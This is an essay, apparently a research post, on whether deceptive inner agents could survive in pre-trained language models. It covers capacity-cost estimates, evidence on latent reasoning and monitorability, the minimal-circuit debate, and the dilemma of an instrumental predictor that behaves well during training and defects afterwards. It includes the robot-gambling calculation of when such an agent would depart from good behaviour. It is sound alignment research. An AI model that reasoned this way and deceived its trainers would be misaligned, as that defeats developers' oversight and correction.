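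The calculation also assumes that the agent's parameters contribute nothing to prediction, and that losing them raises the loss as much as training a slightly smaller network of the same design would. If the parameters do some predictive work as well, the agent raises the loss by less, and may even lower it. The increase would also be smaller if the agent occupied parameters for which training had found little use, and larger if it took over an especially useful part of the network.

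A smaller network also does less computation for each token. In a standard transformer, nearly every parameter is used to process every token, so cutting 1 percent of the parameters removes about 1 percent of the computation. The estimate of 0.0003 nats therefore already includes the computation done with the agent's own parameters, and adding a separate term for it would count it twice.

### What an agent needs beyond prediction

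One percent is an arbitrary figure, and the share an agent would need could be far smaller. An instrumental predictor needs a goal, some ability to plan, knowledge that training scores its predictions, a way to recognize when to stop predicting honestly, and a way for all this to affect its output. A plain predictor of human text already needs much of this. It can't continue a story about a jealous colleague without representing what the colleague wants and how he might get it. And because people write about language models and how developers train them, a good predictor will also have learned about training.

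Adding the goal probably increases the loss very little. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses models that perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls schemers. He counts any training signal as a kind of reward, so the discussion also covers models trained on prediction loss. A schemer trained this way is an instrumental predictor whose goal involves power. Carlsmith's toy estimate is that one concept takes up at most a millionth of a large model's capacity, which is a reasonable ceiling for an average concept if the model represents at least a million of them. At this ceiling, the scaling law implies an added loss of 0.000000028 nats per token, about a twentieth of what one large departure per million tokens adds on average.

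Even this may be more than is needed, because the network may already have the concept. Carlsmith points out that both schemers and other models have to represent things like honesty, human values and reward in detail. They differ in how they use these concepts to guide their behavior. A network that already represents money, for instance, would need only a way to connect that representation to its choice of outputs.

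The prediction loss added by the connection is harder to estimate. A network might represent how a character pursues money without having machinery that could pursue money itself. If the agent needed its own copy of the planning machinery, and the copy took up 0.1 percent of the network, it would add 0.000028 nats of loss, a thousand times more than the concept would. If the agent could use the existing machinery, the added loss would be much smaller. No one has measured which case is closer to the truth.

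An agent that shared the predictor's machinery could add almost no parameters and still interfere with prediction by taking up space in the activations. The activations at each token can carry only a limited amount of information, and prediction already uses them heavily. Monea and colleagues got a gain from relieving them, which suggests that this space is scarce. If the agent kept track of its plans there, they would compete with information about the text. But a small amount of information might be enough, since an idle agent has little to keep track of beyond whether it is time to act.

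For a 70-billion-parameter model, the capacity an agent takes up could plausibly raise the loss by anywhere from a few hundred-millionths of a nat per token, if the agent adds one concept to existing machinery, to a few ten-thousandths, if it needs 1 percent of the network for itself. The low end would be too small to see in a loss curve, but it would matter to an ideal Bayesian learner comparing predictors limited to the same number of parameters. Over ten trillion tokens, 0.000000028 nats per token adds up to about 280,000 nats, far more than the 100 bits that Christiano thought might separate an intended model from a treacherous one.

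### The cost of working out that prediction pays

An instrumental predictor has to infer from its goal that predicting well serves that goal, a step that a plain predictor doesn't need. Carlsmith identifies two kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer needs: reasoning backward from its long-term goal to the value of doing well in training, and continually checking for opportunities to escape or defect. He thinks this could noticeably reduce its performance, and more so if it also tries to undermine its developers' safety work while they still control it.

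He guesses that these disadvantages substantially outweigh any advantage schemers have from simpler goals, though both could be small. In a footnote, he allows that the disadvantage from the reasoning could be negligible compared with everything else that influences training. He also suggests three ways for developers to increase it: put models under more time pressure, make them reason on scratchpads that people can read, and make real opportunities to defect harder to distinguish from traps.

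Pre-training already applies some of this pressure. The network performs a fixed number of operations for each token, however hard the token is to predict. The training text is also fixed, so an agent can't write itself notes to read later and has to do all its reasoning in the activations.

A transformer performs the same number of operations on a trivial token as on a difficult one, which weakens the argument that additional reasoning makes an agent slow. An agent adds no delay for training to penalize, so its reasoning raises the loss only if it displaces something useful. Chinchilla has 80 layers, which process each token one after another. An agent that took over one entire layer would use about 1.25 percent of the parameters and computation, and the scaling law predicts that losing this capacity would raise the loss by 0.0004 nats. A whole layer would be far more than such a short piece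 of reasoning needs, because each layer is thousands of numbers wide and performs many computations in parallel.

The agent could also avoid working out at every token whether predicting well serves its goal, since the answer hardly depends on whether the next word is "the" or "a". Similarly, someone who takes a job for the salary doesn't work out the connection between salary and effort again before every email. The network could reach the conclusion near the beginning of a document and retrieve it at later tokens through attention, which would free some room in the activations at those tokens. Or its parameters could store the conclusion as a standing tendency to predict well.

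But if the network stores the conclusion and never reconsiders it, nothing will make its predictions depart from the data in any situation, and calling it an agent means little. To remain dangerous, it needs at least a check that can reactivate the goal, and storing the conclusion can't remove the parameters and computation that this check requires.

The parameters and computation that the check needs depend on what it has to detect. Recognizing a particular phrase takes very little. Judging whether an apparent opportunity is real or a trap could take a lot of reasoning, and Carlsmith's third suggestion would make it take more. The agent could avoid most of this reasoning by running a crude check on every input and reasoning carefully only when the crude check finds something. It could also reuse what the predictor has learned, since estimating when someone wrote a document and for whom helps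 to predict the next word. The careful reasoning would then add no parameters or computation on ordinary training text, provided that the machinery for it had some other use there.

### How much models can reason without writing

Whether an agent could do this reasoning inside the network depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Evidence from late 2026 has made much weaker an argument one might have made a few years ago, that a language model could do very little this way and that any complicated scheme would have to appear in its output.

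The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

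By comparison, the inference "if I predict badly, training will change me, and then I won't reach my goal" takes a person a few seconds. Current models can do more than enough reasoning for it without writing anything down. But the test doesn't show how much of that ability is left over during ordinary prediction. A model working on a contest problem can devote its computation to the problem, whereas an instrumental predictor would have to reason about its goal while predicting someone else's text. The models in the test also had further training after pre-training, so they are not pure predictors.

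Better prediction itself seems to increase how much a model can do without a chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves when the pre-trained model has lower perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the prediction loss, so it falls whenever the loss does. A loss of 1.937 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.94, and an agent that took 1 percent of the parameters would raise that perplexity by 0.002. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for a strong correlation between a pre-trained model's perplexity and what its later versions can do without written reasoning.

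This complicates the argument from cost. Training is supposed to remove the agent by lowering the loss, but models with lower loss can do more of the unwritten reasoning that the agent depends on. This does not mean that training favors agents, but a short piece of instrumental reasoning probably takes up a shrinking share of what a network can do per token, just as an agent of fixed size takes up a shrinking share of the parameters.

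The network's design also affects how much computation an agent needs and how many parameters. OpenAI found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it does more computation without having more parameters. In the scaling-law estimate, parameters and computation rise and fall together, so the estimate would need a separate term for computation in such a network.

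### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an agent

The extra parameters and computation are small in every case, and real training may not respond to such small differences. The capacity argument is strongest if we set that doubt aside and assume perfect selection. Christiano does this in *Open question*, where he asks whether the circuit with the fewest logic gates, among all those that predict something to a given accuracy, can still contain an agent. However few gates an agent adds, a circuit that does the same job with even one gate fewer would be selected instead.

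Christiano suspected not, since a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning about whether to predict well. *Open question* also suggests that if the agent predicts well, some part of the larger circuit must compute the predictions, so one could keep that part and discard the rest. This intuition is appealing when the agent consists of a predictor with a separate planner attached. It is less clear when the circuit makes its predictions by planning, because there may then be no smaller part that could make them alone.

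In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger answered with a construction. He agreed that a model that behaves well only during training has to spend time checking whether training is over, and should therefore lose to a model without the check. But he argued that selecting for small circuits doesn't constrain everything the winning circuit does.

1. Take a large family of tasks for which the most economical solution is to learn. An example is "classify this image, given these labeled examples", with different examples in each task. The smallest circuit that does well enough on the whole family contains a search procedure. It looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, that suits the task at hand, and then runs the policy.
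2. Suppose that for at least one task in the family, the search finds a deceptive policy. This could happen if the procedure looks for simple policies and the simplest one that works is an agent with some other goal.
3. Combine the family into a single large task. Each run begins in one of the original tasks and never crosses into another, and the required average performance is the same as before.
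4. The smallest circuit for the combined task is then the same circuit as in step 1, because it has to meet the same requirement. On the task from step 2, it finds the deceptive policy and runs it. So there is a single task whose smallest solution behaves deceptively.

The construction works because the smallest circuit for finding policies need not find the smallest policies. Selection removes every unnecessary gate from the search procedure, but not necessarily from the policies it finds. Hubinger called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". The counterexample might fail if the circuit searched only among minimal circuits, but no one had shown how to restrict its search this way.

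One commenter observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit searches, so any property could take the place of deception. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for some family of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task is deceptive. The reverse is trivially true. The proof therefore shows that two open questions are equivalent without answering either. Hubinger accepted that the proof was more general than he had presented it, but replied that the story about search is what makes the assumptions plausible in this case.

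Another commenter objected to that story, arguing that if perfect selection removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also remove unnecessary search. People use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write a direct program, not because a direct program would be slower. The smallest circuit could contain the finished policies and a way to choose among them.

Hubinger answered that stored policies need more gates as tasks are added, while a learning procedure stays the same size. Suppose each stored policy takes a thousand gates and the learning procedure takes ten million. The learning procedure then takes fewer gates once there are more than ten thousand tasks. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, a bowl-shaped curve or surface, and found it hard to believe that a giant table of answers would beat something like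 gradient descent. The commenter agreed about the table when there are infinitely many possible inputs, but still expected the best solution to be a collection of very good direct rules instead of a general search for policies.

That disagreement is about how much structure the tasks share. The smallest circuit needs to learn if new kinds of problems keep appearing, but not if a few thousand rules cover nearly everything. Language models encounter at least some new kinds of problems, since a document can define a new code or game and then use it. They do learn from such documents as they read, as shown by the small transformer that fits a linear rule within its own computation.

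A different sort of counterexample needs no learning. Suppose a circuit predicts the posts of an author who knows that someone is training a predictor on them, and who hides his real aims until the training is over. The smallest accurate circuit may well have to represent those aims, because they explain what he writes. If people keep using the circuit after training, its predictions will begin to serve his aims. The author is a character the circuit simulates, so the circuit is still a plain predictor by the definition used here. But removing every gate that prediction doesn't need would not remove this character, and a predictor without an inner agent could still produce harmful text.

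For inner agents proper, step 2 is the weak point of Hubinger's construction. The learning researchers have found inside small transformers selects among functions such as linear rules, which are far too simple to have goals. To produce an agent, a search that runs within a single document would have to find a policy that can plan, and still have enough computation left to run it. This is less far-fetched than it was in 2019 because models can now do more reasoning without writing it out, but solving a hard contest problem that way is not evidence that a model searches over policies. Christiano's conjecture remains unproved, and Hubinger's construction refutes it only if such a search exists and sometimes finds an agent.

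## Working out what planning machinery gains in prediction

An agent needs machinery for looking ahead, and a good predictor might need it too. If this machinery lowers the loss by more than its parameters and computation raise it, training favors it, and it can't be counted as waste when arguing that an inner agent would increase the loss. In 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3, members of an online forum debated whether training a model to predict text would favor lookahead.

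### The 2020 exchange on lookahead

John Maxwell started the debate with a poem about cheese. Its first two lines rhyme "white" with "night", and the third begins "Cheddar is". The most likely next word is "orange", but a program that always picks the most likely next word would then have almost no rhymes to use. Beam search, a standard method for generating text, is meant to avoid this problem by keeping several partial continuations at once. At each step it extends all of them by a word and keeps only the few with the highest overall probability.

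Maxwell's argument was about training, where the text is already written. Suppose the stored poem continues with "marigold", which the poet then rhymes with "old". A modified GPT could run a beam search before each prediction and mix the first words of the continuations it finds into that prediction. The search finds many good continuations for "marigold" and few for "orange", so the modified version gives "marigold" a higher probability than ordinary GPT does and has a lower loss. Gradient descent would therefore push GPT toward computing something similar inside the network. Maxwell thought beam search would be unusually easy for a transformer to learn, because it needs fewer sequential steps than most optimization methods.

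He worried that the network would then reuse the planning machinery. The training text might contain chess problems such as "black to move and win in 6 turns", and a network that solved them by looking ahead might start planning in other domains. But he didn't know how often lookahead would help, and he thought it might be easier to learn which words are easy to rhyme than to look ahead.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, was skeptical because predicting text is like predicting the weather, where even the best possible forecast is useless beyond a short range. People write to tell readers things they couldn't have worked out from the earlier text, and a predictor doesn't know who is writing or for whom. "Orange" might even be the right guess if the author wanted to illustrate a dead end. In Maxwell's own post, an ellipsis followed "Cheddar is".

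Nostalgebraist also argued that an ideal next-word predictor gains nothing from lookahead, because its probabilities already account for everything that might follow. Another commenter had made the same point but added that a network might approximate beam search to compute those probabilities efficiently. Nostalgebraist saw no reason to expect this, since training would have to produce a predictor that was good in other respects and then add lookahead, even though the gain would be small and beam search would take many parameters.

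Maxwell replied that a perfect predictor would not benefit from "lookahead or anything else". Real predictors are imperfect during and after training, so looking ahead can still improve their predictions, even if the forecasts aren't very accurate. The two did agree that short lookahead in a transformer probably wouldn't develop easily into long lookahead.

### Why the ideal case does not settle the real one

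Another participant thought that lookahead would help very often, and gave the choice between "a" and "an" as an example. Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is probably an article, and which one depends on the noun after it. Suppose the noun will be "accountant" with a probability of 60 percent, "auditor" with 10 percent and "bookkeeper" with 30 percent. The probability of "an" is then 70 percent. An ideal predictor already outputs 70 percent, so considering the nouns again can't improve its answer. In general,

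P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word, continuation | text so far),

where the sum runs over all possible continuations. The probability on the left already includes every future on the right.

This equation determines the correct probability, but it doesn't determine how a network should compute it. A finite network might remember similar sentences, apply a rule of thumb, or estimate the noun and work back to the article. Suppose it knew only how common the articles are in general, and gave "a" 85 percent and "an" 15 percent. Its divergence would be

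0.7 × ln(0.70/0.15) + 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.85) = 0.77 nats.

Estimating the noun would remove this loss. In a 70-billion-parameter model, 1 percent of the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.0003 nats per token, so machinery of that size would make up for the parameters it uses if it saved the full amount about once every 2,600 tokens. But the saving is usually smaller. If the noun takes "a" with a probability of 90 percent, the general frequencies are nearly right and the divergence is only 0.01 nats. A simple rule of thumb might also achieve most of the saving, in which case the more elaborate machinery would gain only the rest.

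So nostalgebraist's point holds in the limit, where the loss has fallen to the entropy of the text and can't go lower. Before that, how much planning machinery improves prediction depends on what the network can already do and what else it could do with the same capacity.

The cheese poem needs more care than the article example, because a model can't improve a prediction by chaining its own predictions forward. If it gives "orange" a probability of 50 percent, the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with "orange" add up to 50 percent, however good the model is. Beam search gets a different answer only because it discards most continuations. Suppose "marigold" has a probability of 10 percent and the most likely line after it has 8 percent, while the most likely line after "orange" has only 1 percent. The best "marigold" continuation then has a probability of 0.8 percent and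 the best "orange" continuation 0.5 percent, so the search picks "marigold".

In effect, beam search favors words that make the following text easier to predict. This normally raises the loss on a fixed text, as it did for the model that favored A because the token after A was certain. But it lowers the loss on the poem because the poet also looked ahead and avoided a word that is hard to rhyme. This kind of lookahead therefore helps a predictor when it reproduces the writer's own planning.

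### How later tokens shape earlier computation

For a network to learn any kind of preparation, training has to reward it. In a transformer, it does so through the part of the gradient that runs from later losses back to earlier positions. Monea and colleagues write out the whole gradient. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on the prediction made at position i of a text with T tokens, and let θᵢ be the network's parameters as used at position i. The parameters are the same everywhere, but labeling them by position shows where each push on them comes from:

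∇L = 1/(T − 1) · Σᵢ [ ∇ℓᵢ + Σ ⱼ﹥ᵢ ∇ℓⱼ ], with both gradients taken with respect to θᵢ.

The term ∇ℓᵢ improves the prediction made at position i, and the inner sum makes the activations there more useful for later predictions. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the computation at the first position receives one term for its own prediction and 4,094 terms for later ones, though many of the later terms may be tiny.

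A network can also represent something at a position where it serves no purpose, because the same parameters run at every position and a feature learned where it is useful can appear elsewhere. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing, and they estimated its effect in their Othello network. They took board squares that did not affect the next legal move and measured which parts of the gradient had led the network to represent them. The loss on the next move made no clear contribution (a 95 percent interval of −4.7 to 2.7, in the units of their measure). Later losses that acted through the stored activations made a small positive contribution (0.6 to 3.1), and circuit sharing probably made the largest (2.9 to 9.9). Activations at a position can therefore contain information about the future even if training never rewarded preparation there.

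### What a network loses when it cannot prepare

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which earlier computation can help later predictions. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. With "breadcrumbs", the network computes something for the current prediction, and the results also help later ones. Their myopic training blocks gradients from later losses to earlier positions, so earlier computation can help later predictions only through breadcrumbs. They used this method to train networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million texts of 64 tokens each.

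| Network | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Works only on the current prediction, but reads earlier activations from the normal network | 3.26 |
| Cannot read earlier positions at all | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic network achieves 1.93 nats of that reduction, so breadcrumbs provide about 94 percent of the benefit. The remaining 0.12 nats is still large. According to the Chinchilla formula, removing roughly a third of the parameters from a network of this size would raise the loss by as much, although the formula was fitted to different text, so the comparison is rough. In the third row, a network that leaves all preparation to another network improves by only 0.02 nats, so preparation interferes little with the current prediction.

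Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap between normal and myopic training widened with size from 70 million parameters upward. Because all of these models had started with normal training, part of the gap may reflect how hard it was for them to unlearn preparing for later tokens on a fairly small amount of text.

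The gap is a poor measure of planning, because much preparation involves no forecast. Rofin and colleagues designed a toy task in which a text begins with random tokens and continues with whichever tokens most often followed the token A. A two-layer transformer can solve it by marking every position that comes right after an A, so that its second layer can find those positions later. The mark doesn't help predict the next random token, and networks with myopic training never learned the task. But the mark records something about the past and doesn't represent any future word. The gap also leaves out the article example, since a myopic network can learn to estimate the noun, which helps predict the next token.

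### Representing where the text is going

Looking inside models as they write provides more direct evidence. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. They built a more readable approximation of part of the network from features, each of which tends to respond to one concept, and traced how the features influenced one another. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

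Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the features affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku is also a chatbot that had further training after pre-training.

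Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, many of them only pre-trained. They averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with, say, "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference while the model read a line ending in "sick". Most models then rhymed with "pain" about as often as they normally found the right rhyme. To check whether the earlier words of the model's second line had also changed to suit the new rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. It picked a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance.

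All 23 models also changed their use of "a" and "an" when the researchers steered them toward a noun that needed the other article. The effects were stronger in models with further training, but models with only pre-training showed them too, so pre-training alone can produce this kind of preparation.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, got more mixed results. They count something as planning only if a representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like the one about financial records. Every model predicted "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, but only the largest did as well with "an", and the smallest two always chose "a". In the models that succeeded, switching off features for words like "accountant"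 made "an" less likely. In those that failed, making the features five times stronger often corrected the article. Even when smaller models worked out that one dog was left, they could still write "there are 1 dog".

Steering the larger Qwen models changed their rhymes in couplets, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the models chose earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. A steered model reached the new rhyme just as often when finishing its original line as when finishing the line it wrote while steered. If it had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have reached it more often from the steered line. This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, but their test can detect a slight fit between a line and its rhyme, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the fit still mattered when the model was already steered toward that rhyme. Both results could be right if the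 preparation is weak or covers only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen did find features in the larger models that seemed to set up short phrases such as "in the night".

Even when a future word can be read from a model's activations, the model may not be using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, which worked in the largest model of each of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63 percent of samples at the most effective layer, with a 95 percent interval of 48 to 78 percent. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, and kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

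Ma and Rui also ran their classifiers on ordinary text. When predicting the model's output eight tokens ahead, the classifiers did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. This fits nostalgebraist's comparison with the weather, although a classifier that tests for one exact token would miss a plan for the topic of a paragraph or the ending of a story. Training data also affects how far a network looks ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that networks trained on an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths also encoded a lot about later steps.

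Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan case by case, depending on how much planning lowers the loss and how much capacity the model has. Their models use separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues similarly found that rhyming and answering questions depend on different attention heads. These findings support Maxwell's claim that imperfect predictors benefit from anticipating later text. They give less support to his worry about reuse, since a mechanism for choosing articles can't do much else.

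### Searching over continuations

None of this requires search, in which a network would generate several continuations, evaluate them and choose one. Getting from an expected "accountant" to "an" takes a single inference. Maxwell made the same distinction in 2020. When a commenter suggested that GPT looks ahead by using concepts that span many words, such as an idiomatic phrase it is partway through, he called this a learned heuristic. He found heuristics much less worrying than search because they are harder to repurpose for planning in unexpected domains. The commenter then suggested that GPT also considers several directions a text might take in parallel. Maxwell replied that the line between heuristics and search isn't sharp, and that what matters is whether the planning would carry over to other domains.

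The result closest to search is that "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Haiku at the same time, and either could have become the rhyme. But the experiment doesn't show that Haiku developed each candidate into a finished line and compared the results. The mechanisms that researchers have traced in other models are simpler. In four examples from Gemma-2 9B, Maar and colleagues attributed 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering to two attention heads that read from the end of the first line. In Qwen-3 14B, features that respond near the end of a line make the model retrieve the rhyme from the previous line.

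Couplets may be too easy to require search. Neural networks can learn to look ahead when a task rewards it, and Ma and Rui cite evidence of this from inside a chess-playing network. The open models in these experiments are also far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which can solve long contest problems without writing out steps. We can't infer from the experiments whether those leading models search.

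Pre-training may also provide only weak pressure to plan. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model fails to predict "an", the training program supplies the word anyway, and the model can then use it to predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text has to continue from its mistakes. This may put more pressure on it to plan, so evidence of planning in a finished chatbot doesn't show that prediction alone produced it.

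### A goal beyond the text

An inner agent would have to choose outputs because they serve a goal that the text did not supply. In the unmodified models, every target the researchers found came from the text. A couplet needs a rhyme and a question needs an answer, so representing both helps a plain predictor. The researchers supplied the injected "green" target themselves. That result suggests that some planning machinery will work toward whatever target it receives, so it might also work toward a goal of the network's own, but it doesn't show that the network has such a goal.

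Evidence of an inner agent would be different, such as a model repeatedly giving a word more probability than its own best estimate, in unrelated texts and always toward the same goal. The couplet and article experiments didn't test for this. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers could look for hidden goals by starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and tracing what caused it inside the network. Starting from a broader action would be necessary because a hidden goal may not be visible in any single word.

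Any reduction in prediction loss from planning machinery comes from the machinery itself, whether or not an agent uses it. A plain predictor with the same machinery predicts just as well, so the reduction gives an agent that makes the same predictions no advantage over it. The reduction does weaken the claim that an agent wastes capacity, because the agent could plan with machinery that already reduces loss enough to justify the capacity it takes up.

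## Agents that predict well as a means to their own goals

Machinery that plans toward a rhyme could in principle plan toward a goal unrelated to the text. An agent with such a goal would still have to persist through training, and the prediction loss it adds depends on how it does that.

### The dilemma

If a network contains an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, the agent can either pursue paperclips now and lose accuracy, or be an instrumental predictor, which predicts well as a means to getting paperclips. Hubinger and colleagues describe this dilemma in their 2023 paper on predictive models. They consider nine structures that a language model might have inside, and conclude that an instrumental predictor is the only one with a goal other than prediction that could perform well enough to remain in a highly capable model.

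An agent that predicts well as a means to its own goals does not add loss by distorting the predictions, because the loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs, whatever the agent's reason for outputting them.

The dilemma leaves out a case that Hubinger and colleagues had described in 2019, in which an agent's goal differs from the training objective but leads to the same behavior during training. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn it on. An agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants light then behave identically, so training that scores only the light can't separate them, and neither agent is pretending. Similarly, an agent inside a predictor could have a goal that happens to coincide with accurate prediction on all the training text. But that goal would have to coincide with accurate prediction on poems,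 source code and badly spelled forum posts alike, and obvious candidates such as grammatical correctness don't.

The 2019 paper illustrates the reasoning of an instrumental agent with a robot on a small grid. Training scores the robot on reaching corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B. It will run five times. If it goes to B on either of the first two runs, training changes its goal to A. After those runs, its goal can't change. A robot that goes to B on the first run reaches it only once, while one that goes to A twice and then to B reaches B three times. A robot that knows these rules will therefore do what training rewards until training ends.

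### What the agent needs

The robot's strategy works because it wants to reach B in later runs as well, knows that going there too early will change its goal, and knows when the training runs are over. To do the same, a language model would need a goal that extends beyond the current token, knowledge of its own situation, and a way to tell training from use.

Next-token training doesn't directly reward goals that extend beyond the current token. It does reward preparing for later tokens in the same document, but the network's outputs for one document don't affect which documents it receives afterwards. The 2019 paper suggested that long-term goals are most likely to arise where actions in one training episode have lasting effects on later ones, which isn't the case when a network predicts stored text. The 2023 paper therefore treats a long-term goal as an additional step that gradient descent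 would have to take. But it warns that a network needs machinery for long-term planning to predict people well, because people pursue long-term goals, and that gradient descent might easily repurpose that machinery. Hubinger and colleagues consider this especially likely if developers apply reinforcement learning after pre-training.

An agent that predicts well as a means to its own goals has to know that its outputs affect how training changes it, although it doesn't need to know what is doing the training. Hubinger and colleagues say this knowledge could help a network predict papers about machine learning, the actions of AI companies, how its own training data was selected, and any of its own outputs that ended up in that data. They expect the benefit to be small, so training could go on for a long time before the knowledge appears, but eventually acquiring it would become the most efficient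 remaining way to lower the loss. The web now holds far more text by and about language models than it did when they wrote this in January 2023, so the benefit has probably grown.

A network can also have the relevant knowledge without applying it to itself. If a prompt describes the network's situation and asks what a person would do in it, only the simulated person has to understand the situation. An instrumental predictor would have to use the knowledge when choosing its own outputs.

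The loss can't directly reward a model for distinguishing training from use, because the training text contains no examples of use. But it does reward some of the necessary skills. The 2023 paper describes the date of a text as a hidden variable that a predictor has to estimate, and a document that mentions events later than anything in the training data is evidence that training has ended. The paper also discusses developers questioning a model after training about hypothetical situations. They can't compare its answers with the facts, so a deceptive model could give almost any answer. Occasional checks against known facts would help only if the model couldn't tell which answers the developers would check, and if no single answer could cause a catastrophe.

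### Gambling on when training ends

The 2019 paper points out that an agent doesn't strictly need to tell training from use, since it can gamble. Suppose the robot can't tell which run it is in and goes to B with probability p each time. Its expected number of visits to B is

p + (1 − p)p + 3p(1 − p)².

The first two terms cover the cases in which training changes the robot's goal, and the last covers the three runs after training. The expression is highest at p = 5/9, or 0.56, where it equals 1.13 visits. (The paper gives the best probability as about 0.61.) That is barely better than the one visit the robot gets by going to B immediately, and the robot gets through training unchanged only 20 percent of the time. A longer training process doesn't improve its chances much. If one departure is enough to change the agent's goal, and the agent will have far more opportunities after training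 than during it, its best policy is to depart at a rate of about once per training process. It then gets through training unchanged with probability e^(−1), or 37 percent.

For a language model, the assumption that one departure from good prediction changes the agent's goal is too strict. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent changes a model only slightly in response to any single mistake. They add that the change doesn't have to correct the goal and could instead improve the agent's planning until it no longer makes mistakes that training can detect. So an agent could occasionally depart and survive even if it can't tell training from use, though that ability would greatly increase what it could gain by waiting.

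### Whether training corrects the goal in time

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) argues that a learned agent is likely to start with a rough proxy for what training rewards, because a proxy needs less supporting machinery than the full training objective. Training then adjusts the agent's goal while the agent learns more about what training rewards. If training corrects the goal first, the agent comes to want what training rewards, which the paper calls internalization. If the agent learns enough first, it starts performing well as a means to its own goal, and the content of that goal stops affecting its outputs. The goal then "crystallizes", because little can change it apart from random drift and any penalty for complexity or computation time.

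An agent that pursues both objectives at once, or misjudges when to depart from good prediction, remains under pressure to change. According to the paper, this mixed state is therefore unstable and should end in either full deception or a corrected goal.

Two features of pre-training make it more likely that training will correct the agent's goal. A standard network carries only its parameters from one batch to the next, so the agent can't keep separate notes between episodes to help it learn the training objective faster. The prediction goal is also simple, so the 2023 paper argues that training probably wouldn't adjust the agent's goal much more slowly than the agent comes to understand the prediction goal.

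### Agents inside a universal predictor

In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano described instrumental predictors in the setting of a universal predictor, an idealized Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. This setting involves no neural networks or gradient descent. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves the starting weight. These starting weights are called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior.

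Suppose the data are the readings of one camera. A straightforward program for producing them simulates our physics and specifies where to find the camera. Specifying the location takes many bits because physics doesn't single it out. Christiano describes an alternative program.

1. It simulates another universe with very simple rules for a very long time. Intelligent life evolves there and comes to control much of it. The program has to describe only the rules, not the life.
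2. The inhabitants discover how simple their universe is. They realize that someone with a universal predictor may in effect be running it, and that what the program reads out of their universe would then count as a prediction.
3. They work out which data streams feed important decisions in other universes, pick one at random, and write its contents wherever the program might read them. Some of the time, they reproduce our camera's readings.
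4. When a false reading would make the predictor's users do something the inhabitants want, they write one.

Until step 4, the inhabitants' predictions are as good as the plain program's, so no earlier data count against them. Step 1 relies on short rules producing complex results. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a grid of cells follows a few simple rules.

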